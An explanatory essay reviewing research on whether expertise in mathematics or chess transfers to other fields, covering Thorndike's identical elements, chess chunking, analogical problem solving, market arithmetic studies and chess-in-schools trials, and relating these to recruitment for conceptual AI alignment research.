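# Far Transfer of Expertise: Does Brilliance in Mathematics or Chess Carry Over to Other Problems?

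## What transfer is, and how it differs from talent

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Schools depend on it, since a pupil who could do arithmetic only in the room where she learned it would have gained very little. Psychologists have argued about it for more than a century. It also matters to employers in a young field with an unusual problem. Few people are trained for the work, so these employers may wonder whether to recruit people who are brilliant at something else, such as mathematics or chess, in the hope that their brilliance will carry over.

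One such field is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some of its work is conceptual alignment research, which means working out what alignment requires and how to state it, rather than running experiments on existing models or proving theorems already stated. Most of the evidence on whether brilliance in another field would help with this research comes from places such as chess clubs, classrooms and psychology laboratories.

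### Near and far transfer

Transfer can do harm as well as good. The University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer* includes Perkins and Salomon's 1992 definition, in which learning in one context "enhances (or undermines)" a related performance in another. A driver from Paris who turns into the wrong lane in London is an example of harmful transfer. The debate about expertise is almost entirely about helpful transfer.

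Near transfer is transfer between tasks that share much of their content or method. The psychologists Sala and Gobet (2017) give everyday examples in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*: someone who knows one brand of smartphone can use another, and someone who can cook spaghetti Bolognese has a head start on chicken pasta. Far transfer is transfer between domains that share little, such as chess and school mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether far transfer happens, but nobody seriously doubts that near transfer does.

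Transfer can fail at several stages, even between closely related subjects. According to *Transfer*, a review of the relevant psychology for biology teachers, a student must recognise that something already learned is relevant, recall it accurately, and then apply it to the new case. A student who understands energy in chemistry may fail at the first stage in biology because the new lecturer uses different words for it. An expert in an unfamiliar field could likewise know the right method and not recognise that it applies.

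"Share little" is vague, and researchers who disagreed about far transfer were often talking about different things. To sort this out, Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, proposed a taxonomy with nine dimensions. Three describe what a person transfers: how general the skill is (a fixed procedure or a broad principle), what sort of improvement to look for (speed, accuracy, or a better approach), and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six describe how far the new context is from the old one. Barnett and Ceci illustrate these six with a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory course and then, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes.

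| Dimension of context | In the course | At home | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Basic genetics | Genetics of eye colour | Near |
| Place | Classroom | Family gathering | Far |
| Time | This semester | The break that follows | Fairly near |
| Function | Coursework | Talk about an expected child | Far |
| Social setting | One person learns | One person explains | Near |
| Form | Reading, exam answers | Conversation | Far |

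The student could fail even though the genetics is the same in both columns. The name of a subject also doesn't determine how far apart two tasks are in the knowledge they require. *Transfer* compares two experiments on whether quizzes help people carry knowledge over. Butler (2010) asked students to apply what they knew about bats' wings to a new aircraft design, and they succeeded. Wooldridge and colleagues (2014) asked students to go from one idea to another within the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution, and they failed. Two ideas on neighbouring pages may share only a chapter heading, while a bat and an aeroplane share a principle of flight.

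Barnett and Ceci concluded that it is "misguided" to estimate a single figure for far transfer, and that researchers had not tested critical conditions for many key questions, so both sides should be careful. Even if chess lessons do nothing for nine-year-olds' arithmetic, twenty years of mathematics might still help an adult researcher. A mathematician who moves into conceptual alignment research needs very different knowledge, but the function and form of the work change much less, since both jobs consist largely of research and written argument.

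### The doctrine of formal discipline

Researchers set out to test a much older claim, the doctrine of formal discipline, which holds that hard study of certain subjects, above all Latin, Greek and geometry, strengthens the mind in general, so that the student afterwards reasons better about everything. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a history of work on transfer, reproduces a description of the doctrine by Edward Thorndike, the psychologist who became its best-known critic. He described a view of the mind as a collection of powers such as attention, memory and reasoning, in which improving a power for one use improves it for all uses. Believers compared the mind to a muscle, or to a machine that one could make more efficient. If they were right, studying Latin would be useful even though nobody speaks it.

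The doctrine influenced what people studied. In 1847 a Mr Green gave an oration to the Royal College of Surgeons of England, *Mental Dynamics, or Groundwork of a Professional Education*. According to a journal's account of it, Latin and Greek grammar would exercise a future surgeon's powers of analysis and synthesis, on which all sound judgment depends. Mathematics was valued less for its uses in the natural world than for the discipline it gave the intellect. In *Formal Discipline*, Bennett (1907) described the common notion of mental power as something one could turn "in any direction, to the solution of any problem". Bennett found this notion in everyday phrases such as "He is a man of ability" and "He has had good mental training".

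Talent is different from the effect of training. A person may have ability without training, and training may have done little for a trained person's ability. People have long confused the two. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) opens with Plato's remark that people with a gift for arithmetic tend to learn other subjects quickly, and that even slow learners become much quicker once they have trained in arithmetic. His claim about talent could be true even if his claim about training is false.

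Locke was interested in the training. He wanted people with the time and opportunity to learn mathematics, "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures". Modern school policy often reflects the same view. Attridge and Inglis cite a report to the British government that says mathematics disciplines the mind and develops problem-solving skills "to a high degree". Thorndike and his colleague Robert Woodworth had tested the general idea experimentally in 1901 and found that practice often failed to carry over even between rather similar tasks.

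### Training and selection

The transfer question is whether training in field A causes better performance in field B. The selection question is whether excellence in A predicts excellence in B, whatever the reason. Selection here means that people who excel in a field already differed from others before they trained in it.

Imagine a school where 20 of 100 pupils join the chess club. On a logic test in September, before the first chess lesson, those 20 average 60 points and the other 80 average 50. In June everyone takes the test again, and both groups have gained 5 points from a year of growing up and going to school. The chess lessons have added nothing to anybody's logic. Yet a teacher who needs a team for a logic contest should still start with the chess club, whose members now average 65 against 55. The answer to the transfer question is no, and the answer to the selection question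 is yes. (If the teacher has each pupil's September score to hand, membership of the club is no further help, because everyone gained the same amount.)

The usual explanation for a gap like the one in September is general cognitive ability, or *g*. People who score well on vocabulary also tend to score better than average on number series and on puzzles about shapes, and *g* is the common factor behind such positive correlations among mental tests. Sala and Gobet point out that general abilities like this also predict school results and performance at work. A person who brings a lot of ability to chess will therefore probably bring it to other things as well.

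Researchers report such gaps as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. Sala and Gobet pooled studies comparing chess players with non-players and found that the players were half a standard deviation ahead in overall cognitive ability. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average player scores higher than about 69 percent of non-players. Sala and Gobet think it much more likely that cleverer people take up chess and do well at it than that chess makes people cleverer, though the gap alone is compatible with either explanation.

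Attridge and Inglis found something close to the imaginary chess club in real schools. They followed English pupils of about sixteen, some of whom had chosen mathematics and some English literature without mathematics. Near the start and at the end of the school year, the pupils took several tests, including a short version of Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that psychologists use to measure the ability to solve new problems. At the start the mathematics pupils averaged 9.64 out of 18 and the literature pupils 6.94, an effect size of about 0.8. By the end of the year the averages were 10.64 and 7.32. Both groups had improved a little, and the difference between their gains was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 82 pupils in both rounds, the study could easily have missed a small benefit of mathematics, but most of the final gap was clearly there at the beginning. The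 mathematics pupils did change more than the others on the study's main measure, reasoning with "if … then" statements, so the same course can alter one ability while leaving another about where it was.

In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) tested people ranging from students to professors of mathematics once on 11 reasoning tasks. In general, those with more training completed more of the tasks correctly. Mathematics may have taught the professors to reason, or people who reasoned well from the start may have stayed long enough to become professors. A single round of testing can't distinguish between these explanations, which is why a study with two rounds is more useful.

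The best way to isolate the effect of training is to assign people to it at random, so that the groups start out equal on average. But children who get exciting new chess lessons may expect to do better, and may try harder in the final test because somebody has taken an interest in them. A good trial therefore includes an active control group, which does a different but equally engaging activity, so that both groups have similar expectations and get similar attention. In the trials that Sala and Gobet pooled, most of the apparent benefit to other skills disappeared when the comparison group was an active one.

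A head teacher who puts chess on the timetable to improve arithmetic is relying on transfer. An employer who hires a chess master can benefit from selection alone, but if selection is the only benefit, sending existing staff to chess lessons would waste money. The employer should also ask whether a chess title provides information that a cheaper test of general ability would not.

### Well-defined and ill-defined problems

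Fields differ in their kinds of problems as well as their subject matter. A well-defined problem, such as a sudoku, has a stated goal, known permitted moves and a test of whether an answer is right. In an ill-defined problem, such as how to make a town centre more pleasant, somebody must first work out the goal, the permitted moves or the test. Chess and school mathematics look well-defined, so a sceptic might say that skill at them is the wrong kind of skill for a field where people are still working out what the questions are.

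The classic analysis suggests that the line is harder to draw than that. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-defined problem, which Simon calls "well structured." First, there is a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution. Second, one can describe the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, one can describe every move from state to state. Fourth, whatever the solver may learn about the problem along the way fits into the same kind of description. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the description gets the laws of nature exactly right. Sixth, all of this holds in practice, with a feasible amount of computing and searching.

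Hardly any problem is fully well defined. Even proving a theorem in formal logic can fall short, although a mechanical checker can confirm the proof. A person who is stuck may borrow an analogy from another theorem or reason about the formal language from outside it, and is then using knowledge that the original description of the problem didn't contain. Simon thought that what people call ingenuity generally requires a step of this kind. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so players rely on rough judgments of which positions are good and have to think again when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon therefore considered a whole game an ill-defined problem, though choosing a single move may be a well-defined one.

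Designing a house starts as an ill-defined problem. There is no agreed test of a good design, and nobody could list in advance all the shapes and materials an architect might consider. Architects cope by breaking the job up. They divide the house into a floor plan and a structure. The structure leads to utilities, which include a heating system. The architect remembers, or looks up, that the system must hold the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside, and an engineer can calculate how to do that. The pieces may clash later, so part of an architect's training is learning to divide the work in a way that minimizes clashes. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments each handling a fairly well-defined part of a very ill-defined problem.

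A problem can thus become well-defined as someone works on it, and Simon came close to saying that every well-defined problem began as an ill-defined one. He wanted to show that computers would need no fundamentally new methods for ill-defined problems. He argued from worked examples and didn't measure people's performance, so his argument can't show that someone who is good at well-defined problems will also be good at ill-defined ones. It does suggest that mathematicians also work on ill-defined problems, since finding a hard proof often means finding a new way to set the problem up. But the architect got from "design a house" to a heating calculation by drawing on a large store of knowledge about houses, and a mathematician who enters an unfamiliar field lacks the equivalent knowledge.

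## Why expertise tends to be narrow: theories and laboratory experiments

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth wanted to know whether practice at one task carries over even to a very similar one. They thought common observation already showed that it doesn't carry over to very different tasks, such as from noticing words to following a lecture on metaphysics.

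### Shared elements

In the experiment they describe most fully, six people guessed the areas of pieces of paper cut into rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes. Each had a reference card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres. They then practised on rectangles only, looking up the right answer and writing down their error after each guess, for a thousand guesses or more. Finally, they took the original test again.

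All six became good at the practised rectangles, with average errors of about 4 square centimetres or less. With the other shapes, which covered the same range of sizes, four people improved and two got worse. One person's average error fell from 28 to 5.2, another's only from 22.5 to 18.7, and a third person's rose from 17 to 20. Accuracy varied even between rectangles of nearly the same size. One person's typical error was 6.2 for a rectangle of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for a rectangle of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth checked six sets of guesses for jumps like this and found too many for chance to explain in four of them.

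Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements", which could be facts, habits or ideas. For example, someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use that knowledge to judge the area of a triangle. The person whose error fell from 28 to 5.2 had learned to correct for a constant bias, which helps with any shape. This theory is still the usual explanation of why near transfer is common and far transfer rare. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that analytic geometry should help a student with calculus because the two overlap, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should.

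Evidence from six people, with no comparison group, is weak support for a theory of the mind. In a review, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also criticize the theory for ignoring where people direct their attention and whether they work out the relevant principle. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), cite Judd's 1908 experiments, in which people threw darts at underwater targets. Water bends light, so the target isn't quite where it appears to be, and the experiments showed the value of understanding this rather than copying a fixed procedure.

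The theory of shared elements is testable only if its elements are listed beforehand. Otherwise, a defender could count the principle of refraction as an element that one throw shares with the next, and could explain any other success the same way after the fact.

Thorndike and Woodworth recognized that two abilities might go together because of talent rather than training. They thought this hardly mattered, since a colleague had found almost no correlation among the mental tests that Columbia University gave its students. Their doubts about training have held up much better than their doubts about general talent, which later research on *g* went against.

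### Counting the elements

In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), Singley and Anderson made the elements of a skill countable by describing it as a set of production rules, each of the form "if the situation is this, do that". One rule for a text editor might be "if you want to delete a word and the cursor is at its start, press a certain key". People in their studies learned one text editor and then another. If the second editor requires 100 rules and 70 of them also belong to the first, somebody who has mastered the first has only 30 rules left to learn, and should learn the second in correspondingly less time.

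This gives definite predictions for text editors. It predicts almost no transfer to distant fields, more or less by construction, because a rule about cursors can never apply to a chess position. It is hard to tell whether that is a discovery about people or a result of writing the rules so specifically.

Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, breaks the rules into smaller pieces. Each of these primitive elements moves or compares a single piece of information, whatever it is about, and even one step in a task takes several of them. As people practise, they combine the elements into larger units that still aren't tied to any particular content. Two tasks that look unrelated can therefore share a unit such as "keep this item in mind while checking that one", so practice at one can help with the other.

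Taatgen built computer models on this principle. They matched the amount of transfer between text editors better than Singley and Anderson's rule count did. They also reproduced experiments in which practice at switching between tasks improved people's scores on other tests of mental control. These models are the best reason in the theoretical literature to think that far transfer is possible. However, he built them to fit existing results, so they are only as reliable as those results, and larger trials are needed to show whether this kind of training has such wide effects. The tasks also take only seconds, and nothing in the models implies that the units a mathematician picks up over twenty years would make up much of the skill needed for another kind of research.

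### What a chess master remembers

Psychologists have studied chess more closely than any other field to learn what experts acquire. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered better moves than weaker players did. He had expected masters to think further ahead or to consider more moves, but he found no such difference. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

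Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares after one look, the club player about eight and the beginner four. For nine positions where no exchange of pieces was under way, the master got 81 percent right, the club player 49 and the beginner 33. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

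If chess had improved the master's general memory, the master should have remembered the scrambled boards better too. Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees chunks, familiar groups of pieces that the player remembers as one unit, much as a reader remembers a word rather than its letters. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who recalls 20 pieces is probably recalling five groups of four.

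To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed the players' hands. Players tended to put down several pieces in quick succession, pause, and then put down several more. Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks. In a second task, the players copied a position that they could look at as often as they liked, and Chase and Simon counted the pieces placed after each glance as a chunk. The timings in the two tasks were similar. A later repetition supported the two-second boundary, though the masters in it used considerably larger chunks.

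Strong chess players remember scrambled boards slightly better than weak players do, so the textbook contrast between real and scrambled boards is too neat. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 comparisons between strong and weak players. The strongest group remembered scrambled boards better than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own study. Players rated 400 Elo points higher, a lead that predicts about ten times the opponent's score, remembered about one more piece on a scrambled board and about five more on a real one. Strong players also put fewer pieces on wrong squares, so they weren't simply guessing more.

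Gobet and Simon attributed chess masters' better recall of scrambled boards to their knowledge of more patterns, since randomly placed pieces sometimes form a familiar one. A computer program that had learned patterns from real games also got better at scrambled boards as it learned more of them. The program had no general memory to improve, so the masters' advantage need not reflect general memory training.

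Chunking theory did need to change its account of short-term memory. Chase and Simon thought that short-term memory held a label for each chunk. If so, a distracting task between seeing the board and rebuilding it should wipe out the labels, but experimenters found that it did little harm to recall. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed template theory. A template begins as a chunk for a type of position that the player meets very often, such as one reached from a popular opening. It has a fixed core of pieces, plus slots that the player can quickly fill with the details of the current game. One template can cover much of the board, and because it is in long-term memory, a distraction can't easily disturb it.

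Both versions of the theory imply that most of what a master has learned is useless outside chess. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. These seem to be patterns on particular squares, since players remember mirror images of positions less well than the originals. Knowing pawn formations can't help with fractions, which is one reason to be sceptical of chess lessons as a way to teach arithmetic. Knowledge is fairly specialised even within chess. In 2009 Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested strong players who specialised in different openings. On positions from their own speciality, the players performed like people one standard deviation above them in general chess skill. Sala and colleagues cite this among the evidence that skill drops even when experts move between parts of one field.

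But memory for positions is only part of playing chess. The theory explains why masters think of good moves so quickly, though it explains less about habits such as looking for the opponent's best reply before settling on a plan. If anything useful carries over from chess to other work, it is more likely to be a habit like this than a chunk, and these experiments didn't measure such habits.

### Noticing the likeness

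Shared elements may be necessary for transfer, but they aren't enough. In the late 1970s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem after, in effect, showing them how to solve it.

The problem came from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without destroying the healthy tissue around it. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up to a strong dose only where they meet. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, chose the problem partly because it is ill-defined, so people suggest many different solutions.

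Before trying the tumour problem, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to the fortress all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the small groups to the weak rays.

Gick and Holyoak varied how the students met the story and whether anyone told them it might help. Students who received this hint were not told how the story resembled the problem.

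| What the students had | Share who found the answer |
|---|---|
| No story | 8 percent of 50 |
| The story in front of them, with a hint | 76 percent of 47 |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, no hint | 20 percent of 15 |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, with a hint | 92 percent of 12 |
| Only the relevant story, memorised, no hint | 41 percent of 17 |
| The same 17 students, after a hint as well | 76 percent |

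The rows with three stories are the most informative. Students were randomly assigned to get a hint or not, and both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 33 of its 43 points. Twelve of the 15 students without a hint said it hadn't occurred to them to use any of the stories. Of the three who found the answer, two gave only part of it and also said they hadn't thought of the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the likeness and used it. With a hint, nearly everyone could pick out the right story and apply it. The groups were tiny, but the gap is very large, and Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students did significantly better with a hint.

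So in this case people mostly failed to notice the likeness, and had little trouble using it once they were given a hint. But even with a hint, people don't always find the solution. In another version of the story, the general divides the army in the same way, but his problem is less like the one about the rays, because he wants to stage a parade that the whole country can see. With that story and a hint, only 49 percent found the answer about the rays, compared with 76 percent for the attack story.

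Noticing an analogy is also easily disrupted. In a later experiment, transfer was weak when six minutes separated the stories from the tumour problem, and there was none if the problem also came in a different setting. More examples seem to help. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe work in which people read two stories with the same kind of solution, on the theory that comparing them produces a general rule, or schema, that is easier to apply than either story. In their own experiments, they looked for the limits of this benefit. If the theory is right, a mathematician who has met one structure in dozens of different places might be quicker to see it in the next.

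### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

The students who read about the fortress had known the story for less than an hour. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested whether people carry over skills they have used every day for years. They studied 1,436 children who sold goods in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling.

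In Kolkata, researchers posed as customers and bought awkward quantities from children working in markets. A researcher might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change. By their second try, at least 95 percent of the 201 children got each sale right, mostly in their heads. The researchers then identified themselves and gave the children a standard school test. Only 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, though most had been in school long enough to have been taught how. In the same comparison in Delhi, 96 percent or more succeeded in the market and 15 percent in written division.

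The Delhi schoolchildren showed the opposite pattern. Of the first 200, 56 percent could do the written division. But in a pretend market with plastic goods and money, only about 60 percent could work out what a customer owed, even with paper and unlimited time. In a later round, with a time limit and no paper, 10 percent gave the right change.

That comparison may be unfair, since children who have never run a stall might find a toy market confusing or too exciting. So the researchers also used a kind of word problem both groups knew. Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market, where a kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90. If he buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, how much money does he have left? (The answer is 137 rupees.) Without paper, 36 percent of the working children solved it on the first attempt, compared with 1 percent of the schoolchildren.

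Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations. Paying the working children for correct answers made no difference, and neither did offering the schoolchildren tokens for gifts. Starting with market problems made the working children less stressed, but no better at abstract subtraction. The two groups seem to have learned different methods. Many working children solved problems like 11 × 43 by adding 43 to 10 × 43. Many schoolchildren wrote out long columns, and some multiplied by repeatedly adding the same number or by making tally marks.

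Hints worked well for the tumour problem but had almost no effect here. Suggesting that working children imagine an abstract sum as a sale didn't raise their scores, nor did suggesting that either group use round numbers. A reminder is enough for a student who knows the fortress story, because the story contains the whole solution, but it can't give a fast mental method to a child who adds slowly on paper. Failure to notice that a known solution applies is therefore only part of why skills don't transfer, and it probably matters least when the new task needs a procedure that the person never learned.

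The title of the paper is a little stronger than its results. The researchers did not assign children to markets or schools at random, they recruited whichever market children they could find, and the schoolchildren in Delhi were about a grade ahead. There was also some transfer. When the researchers described the sales in words and allowed paper and plenty of time, the first group of schoolchildren got 96 percent right. Working children who still attended school did almost twice as well at abstract problems as those who had left, but they did no better at the word problem about Vishal, so what they had learned in school did not carry over to it. It's striking to find so little transfer within arithmetic, where the shared elements are so obvious.

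### When a familiar solution gets in the way

Prior knowledge can also make people worse at a new problem. Gick and Holyoak's students showed signs of this. Those who had read about the attack on the fortress came up with an average of 1.17 ideas, not counting the answer with several rays, while those who had read no story came up with 2.12. Of the students without a story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who had read the attack story.

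Some students borrowed a bad idea. In one experiment they had to invent their own plan for the general, and many suggested sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Of these students, 42 percent then proposed spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14 percent of the others. This doesn't work, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. (Students had instructions to write down every idea, including ones they rejected, so they may not have believed in it.)

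Psychologists call this kind of fixation a mental set. In an experiment by Abraham Luchins, people measured out water with three jars. After several problems that needed the same roundabout method, they kept using it on problems with a much shorter solution. Experts have had far more practice with their methods than these people had with the jars, so one might expect experts to be more prone to mental set.

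In *Expertise as Mental Set*, Jennifer Wiley (1998) asked people who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little to find one word that goes with each of three others. She chose some of the words to suggest a baseball phrase that would not lead to the answer. A baseball fan who sees "plate" is likely to think of "home", and may find it hard to think of anything else. The people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on these misleading items. Although the task was only a word puzzle, it isolates the effect well, because their knowledge was a handicap only when the puzzle seemed to call for it.

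Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found the same thing in experts working in their own field. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), they showed strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had spotted the familiar win said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. They were unaware that the first idea was still directing their attention.

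A companion paper of the same year, *Inflexibility of Experts*, measured how much a familiar but inferior solution impaired experts' play. It reduced them to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players, so expertise seems to cause fixation but, at a high enough level, also to protect against it. A mathematician who changes fields might get the fixation without the protection, because they bring a strong sense of what a promising approach looks like but lack the experience in the new field that would show them when it doesn't fit.

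### Preparation for future learning

Almost all of these experiments give people a new task and measure how well they do it immediately and on their own. Bransford and Schwartz think this is why the results look so discouraging. They compare the participants, who can't consult books or colleagues or try something and revise it, to a sequestered jury. Employers want new recruits who will learn the job quickly, even if they don't know everything on the first day. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose measuring transfer as preparation for future learning, meaning how much faster or better people learn something new because of what they learned before.

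Thorndike and Woodworth warned in 1901 that they had tested people's ability after training, not their ability to improve. Practice at one task might not help a person perform another at first, but it might still help them improve at the second task sooner.

Among other evidence, Bransford and Schwartz cite Singley and Anderson's work on text editors, in which knowing an earlier editor helped much more on the second day than on the first. A single test on the first day would have missed most of the benefit.

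In another study, Bransford, Schwartz and two colleagues asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to plan how to save the bald eagle from extinction. Neither group produced a workable plan. None of the college students, for example, mentioned that young eagles can imprint on the humans who feed them. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out first. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students were much more likely to ask what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, or whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. On this measure, their general education had prepared them to learn about eagles, even though it hadn't taught them how to save the species.

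This result is appealing but weak evidence. College students are older than ten-year-olds, and most colleges select their students, so age and ability may explain the better questions as much as biology lessons do. The study also didn't test whether the better questions would lead to better second plans after, say, a month of research in a library.

Schwartz and Bransford (1998) tested ways of preparing college students to learn theories of memory from a lecture. One group looked for patterns in simplified data from classic experiments, while another summarised a textbook chapter that described the same experiments and explained the results. Both groups then heard the same lecture. A third group studied the data twice and heard no lecture. When all the students were asked to predict the outcome of a new experiment, those who had studied the data and heard the lecture did much better than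 those who had written summaries and heard it. The students who had only studied the data did very badly. Working through the data had made the lecture more useful, but a test before the lecture would probably have shown no benefit.

This supports the claim that tests of immediate performance can miss a real effect. But neither study shows far transfer, because the data, the lecture and the final test in one were all about memory, and the text editors in the other were similar to each other. An experiment in which people learned one subject and then learned a distant one unusually fast would help the case for hiring mathematicians in other fields. Bransford and Schwartz have shown that the standard method could overlook such an effect, which is a good reason to look for it.

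### From an hour in the laboratory to a career

In some ways, transferring knowledge is much harder in the laboratory than in a job. Somebody who moves into a new field has months to learn it and can ask colleagues who already know it. A colleague might supply the kind of hint that raised students' success rate from 20 percent to 92 percent, perhaps just by remarking that a problem looks like one in game theory. This suggests that an outsider will be more useful in a mixed team than alone, though somebody in the team still has to know enough about both fields to see the similarity.

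Laboratory experiments also make transfer easier than it is in real research. Gick and Holyoak wrote the fortress story to fit the tumour problem, so a hint to use it was always good advice. A researcher with an unsolved problem may find a hundred theorems that look relevant and none that fits. The students who spread the rays out over time also had a story that resembled the problem. Deciding that an analogy is bad can take a researcher longer than finding it, and an hour-long experiment with a known answer hardly tests that skill.

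Laboratory experiments are also much shorter than an expert's training. Gobet and Simon repeat an estimate that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, and an experimenter can't assign students to ten years of mathematics. Short experiments are good at showing how transfer fails, because they can change one thing at a time, but they can't show how much transfer would build up over a decade. It may be very little if experts mostly gain chunks, but it could be more if they also gain general schemas or Taatgen's reusable units.

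A well-run experiment is also of little use for studying talent, because random assignment balances talent between the groups. In one experiment, however, Gick and Holyoak let students invent their own plans for the general, so differences in talent could affect the results. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army among several roads, 41 percent found the matching answer for the tumour, compared with 13 percent of the other 23. Solving the first problem may have helped with the second, or the better problem-solvers may have solved both. Gick and Holyoak thought the first problem had helped, because the class as a whole did better than students who had never seen it, and because most of those who solved both said so. Under either explanation, though, an employer who could hire only from that class should start with the 22, as with the imaginary chess club.

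## Trials of chess, music and memory training

Some training programmes last for weeks or months, longer than an hour in the laboratory but shorter than ten years in a profession. Some schools teach chess or music partly to improve pupils' other work, and companies sell computer exercises that they say will improve thinking. Researchers call these programmes cognitive training if they aim to improve general abilities and not just skill at chess, music or the exercises.

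The reasoning is close to the doctrine of formal discipline. Chess relies heavily on concentration, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). If practice strengthens these abilities, everything that depends on them should improve, including school mathematics. Supporters point out that the brain changes with experience. They also point out that chess players and musicians are more intelligent on average, although selection could explain that equally well.

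Working-memory training tests this reasoning most directly, because it exercises a general ability without involving chess or music. In a typical exercise, the n-back task, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a certain number of steps earlier. In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who had practised a working-memory task also did better on a test of fluid intelligence. Gobet and Sala write in *Cognitive training* that the field is now a multi-billion-dollar industry and that the US military uses its techniques.

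Chess lessons could also improve a pupil's mathematics by teaching some of it directly. A bishop is worth three pawns, and the board is a grid with coordinates, so a chess course includes a little arithmetic and geometry. A pupil could benefit from these shared elements without any broader change in how she thinks.

### Chess lessons and school mathematics

*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 24 studies with 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who didn't. The chess groups did better in mathematics (effect size 0.38) and reading (0.25), and longer courses had larger effects. But almost none of the studies had an active control group, so the novelty of the lessons alone might explain the gains.

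A single trial in England, with results published the same year, involved about three-quarters as many pupils as those 24 studies combined. According to its entry in ISRCTN (2013), a public register of trials, the charity Chess in Schools and Communities would recruit 100 primary schools with many disadvantaged pupils, and researchers at the Institute of Education in London would choose 50 of them at random. In those 50, every pupil in Year 5 (aged nine or ten) would have an hour of chess a week for 30 weeks, while the other 50 carried on as usual. Before the draw, the researchers would sort the schools by characteristics such as past mathematics results, to make the two halves alike. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the trial, says in *Chess in Primary Schools* that experienced chess players taught the lessons, which were meant to replace subjects such as music or PE.

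In June 2015, a year after the lessons ended, the pupils took the national tests that English children sit at the end of primary school. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016), in *Chess in Schools*, found no evidence that chess had improved their results in mathematics, reading or science. They also found no benefit in mathematics for the poorest of the 4,009 pupils, those eligible for free school meals. Half the pupils liked the lessons a lot and only 8 percent disliked them. Teachers were very positive about chess's effect on pupils' skills and behaviour, which suggests that their impressions are a poor guide to a programme's effect on test scores. In a later article, *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?* (2017), the same researchers argued that weak research designs had undermined the earlier, more encouraging evidence.

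Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, raised two objections to the trial. Foley was from the charity that ran the lessons. Earlier studies had tested pupils soon after the course, and a benefit might have faded in the year before this trial's test. The mathematics test may also have been too easy. The average score was 70 percent and about half the pupils scored above 75 percent, so the best pupils had little room to improve.

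The second objection is weaker because a pupil scoring 55 or 60 percent had plenty of room to improve. The first is right about what the trial measured, but a benefit that vanishes within a year isn't very useful to a school, and would be even less useful to somebody planning a career. The delay also allowed time for the kind of benefit that Bransford and Schwartz call preparation for future learning to appear. If chess had made these children quicker to learn mathematics, another year of mathematics lessons should have widened the gap between the two groups.

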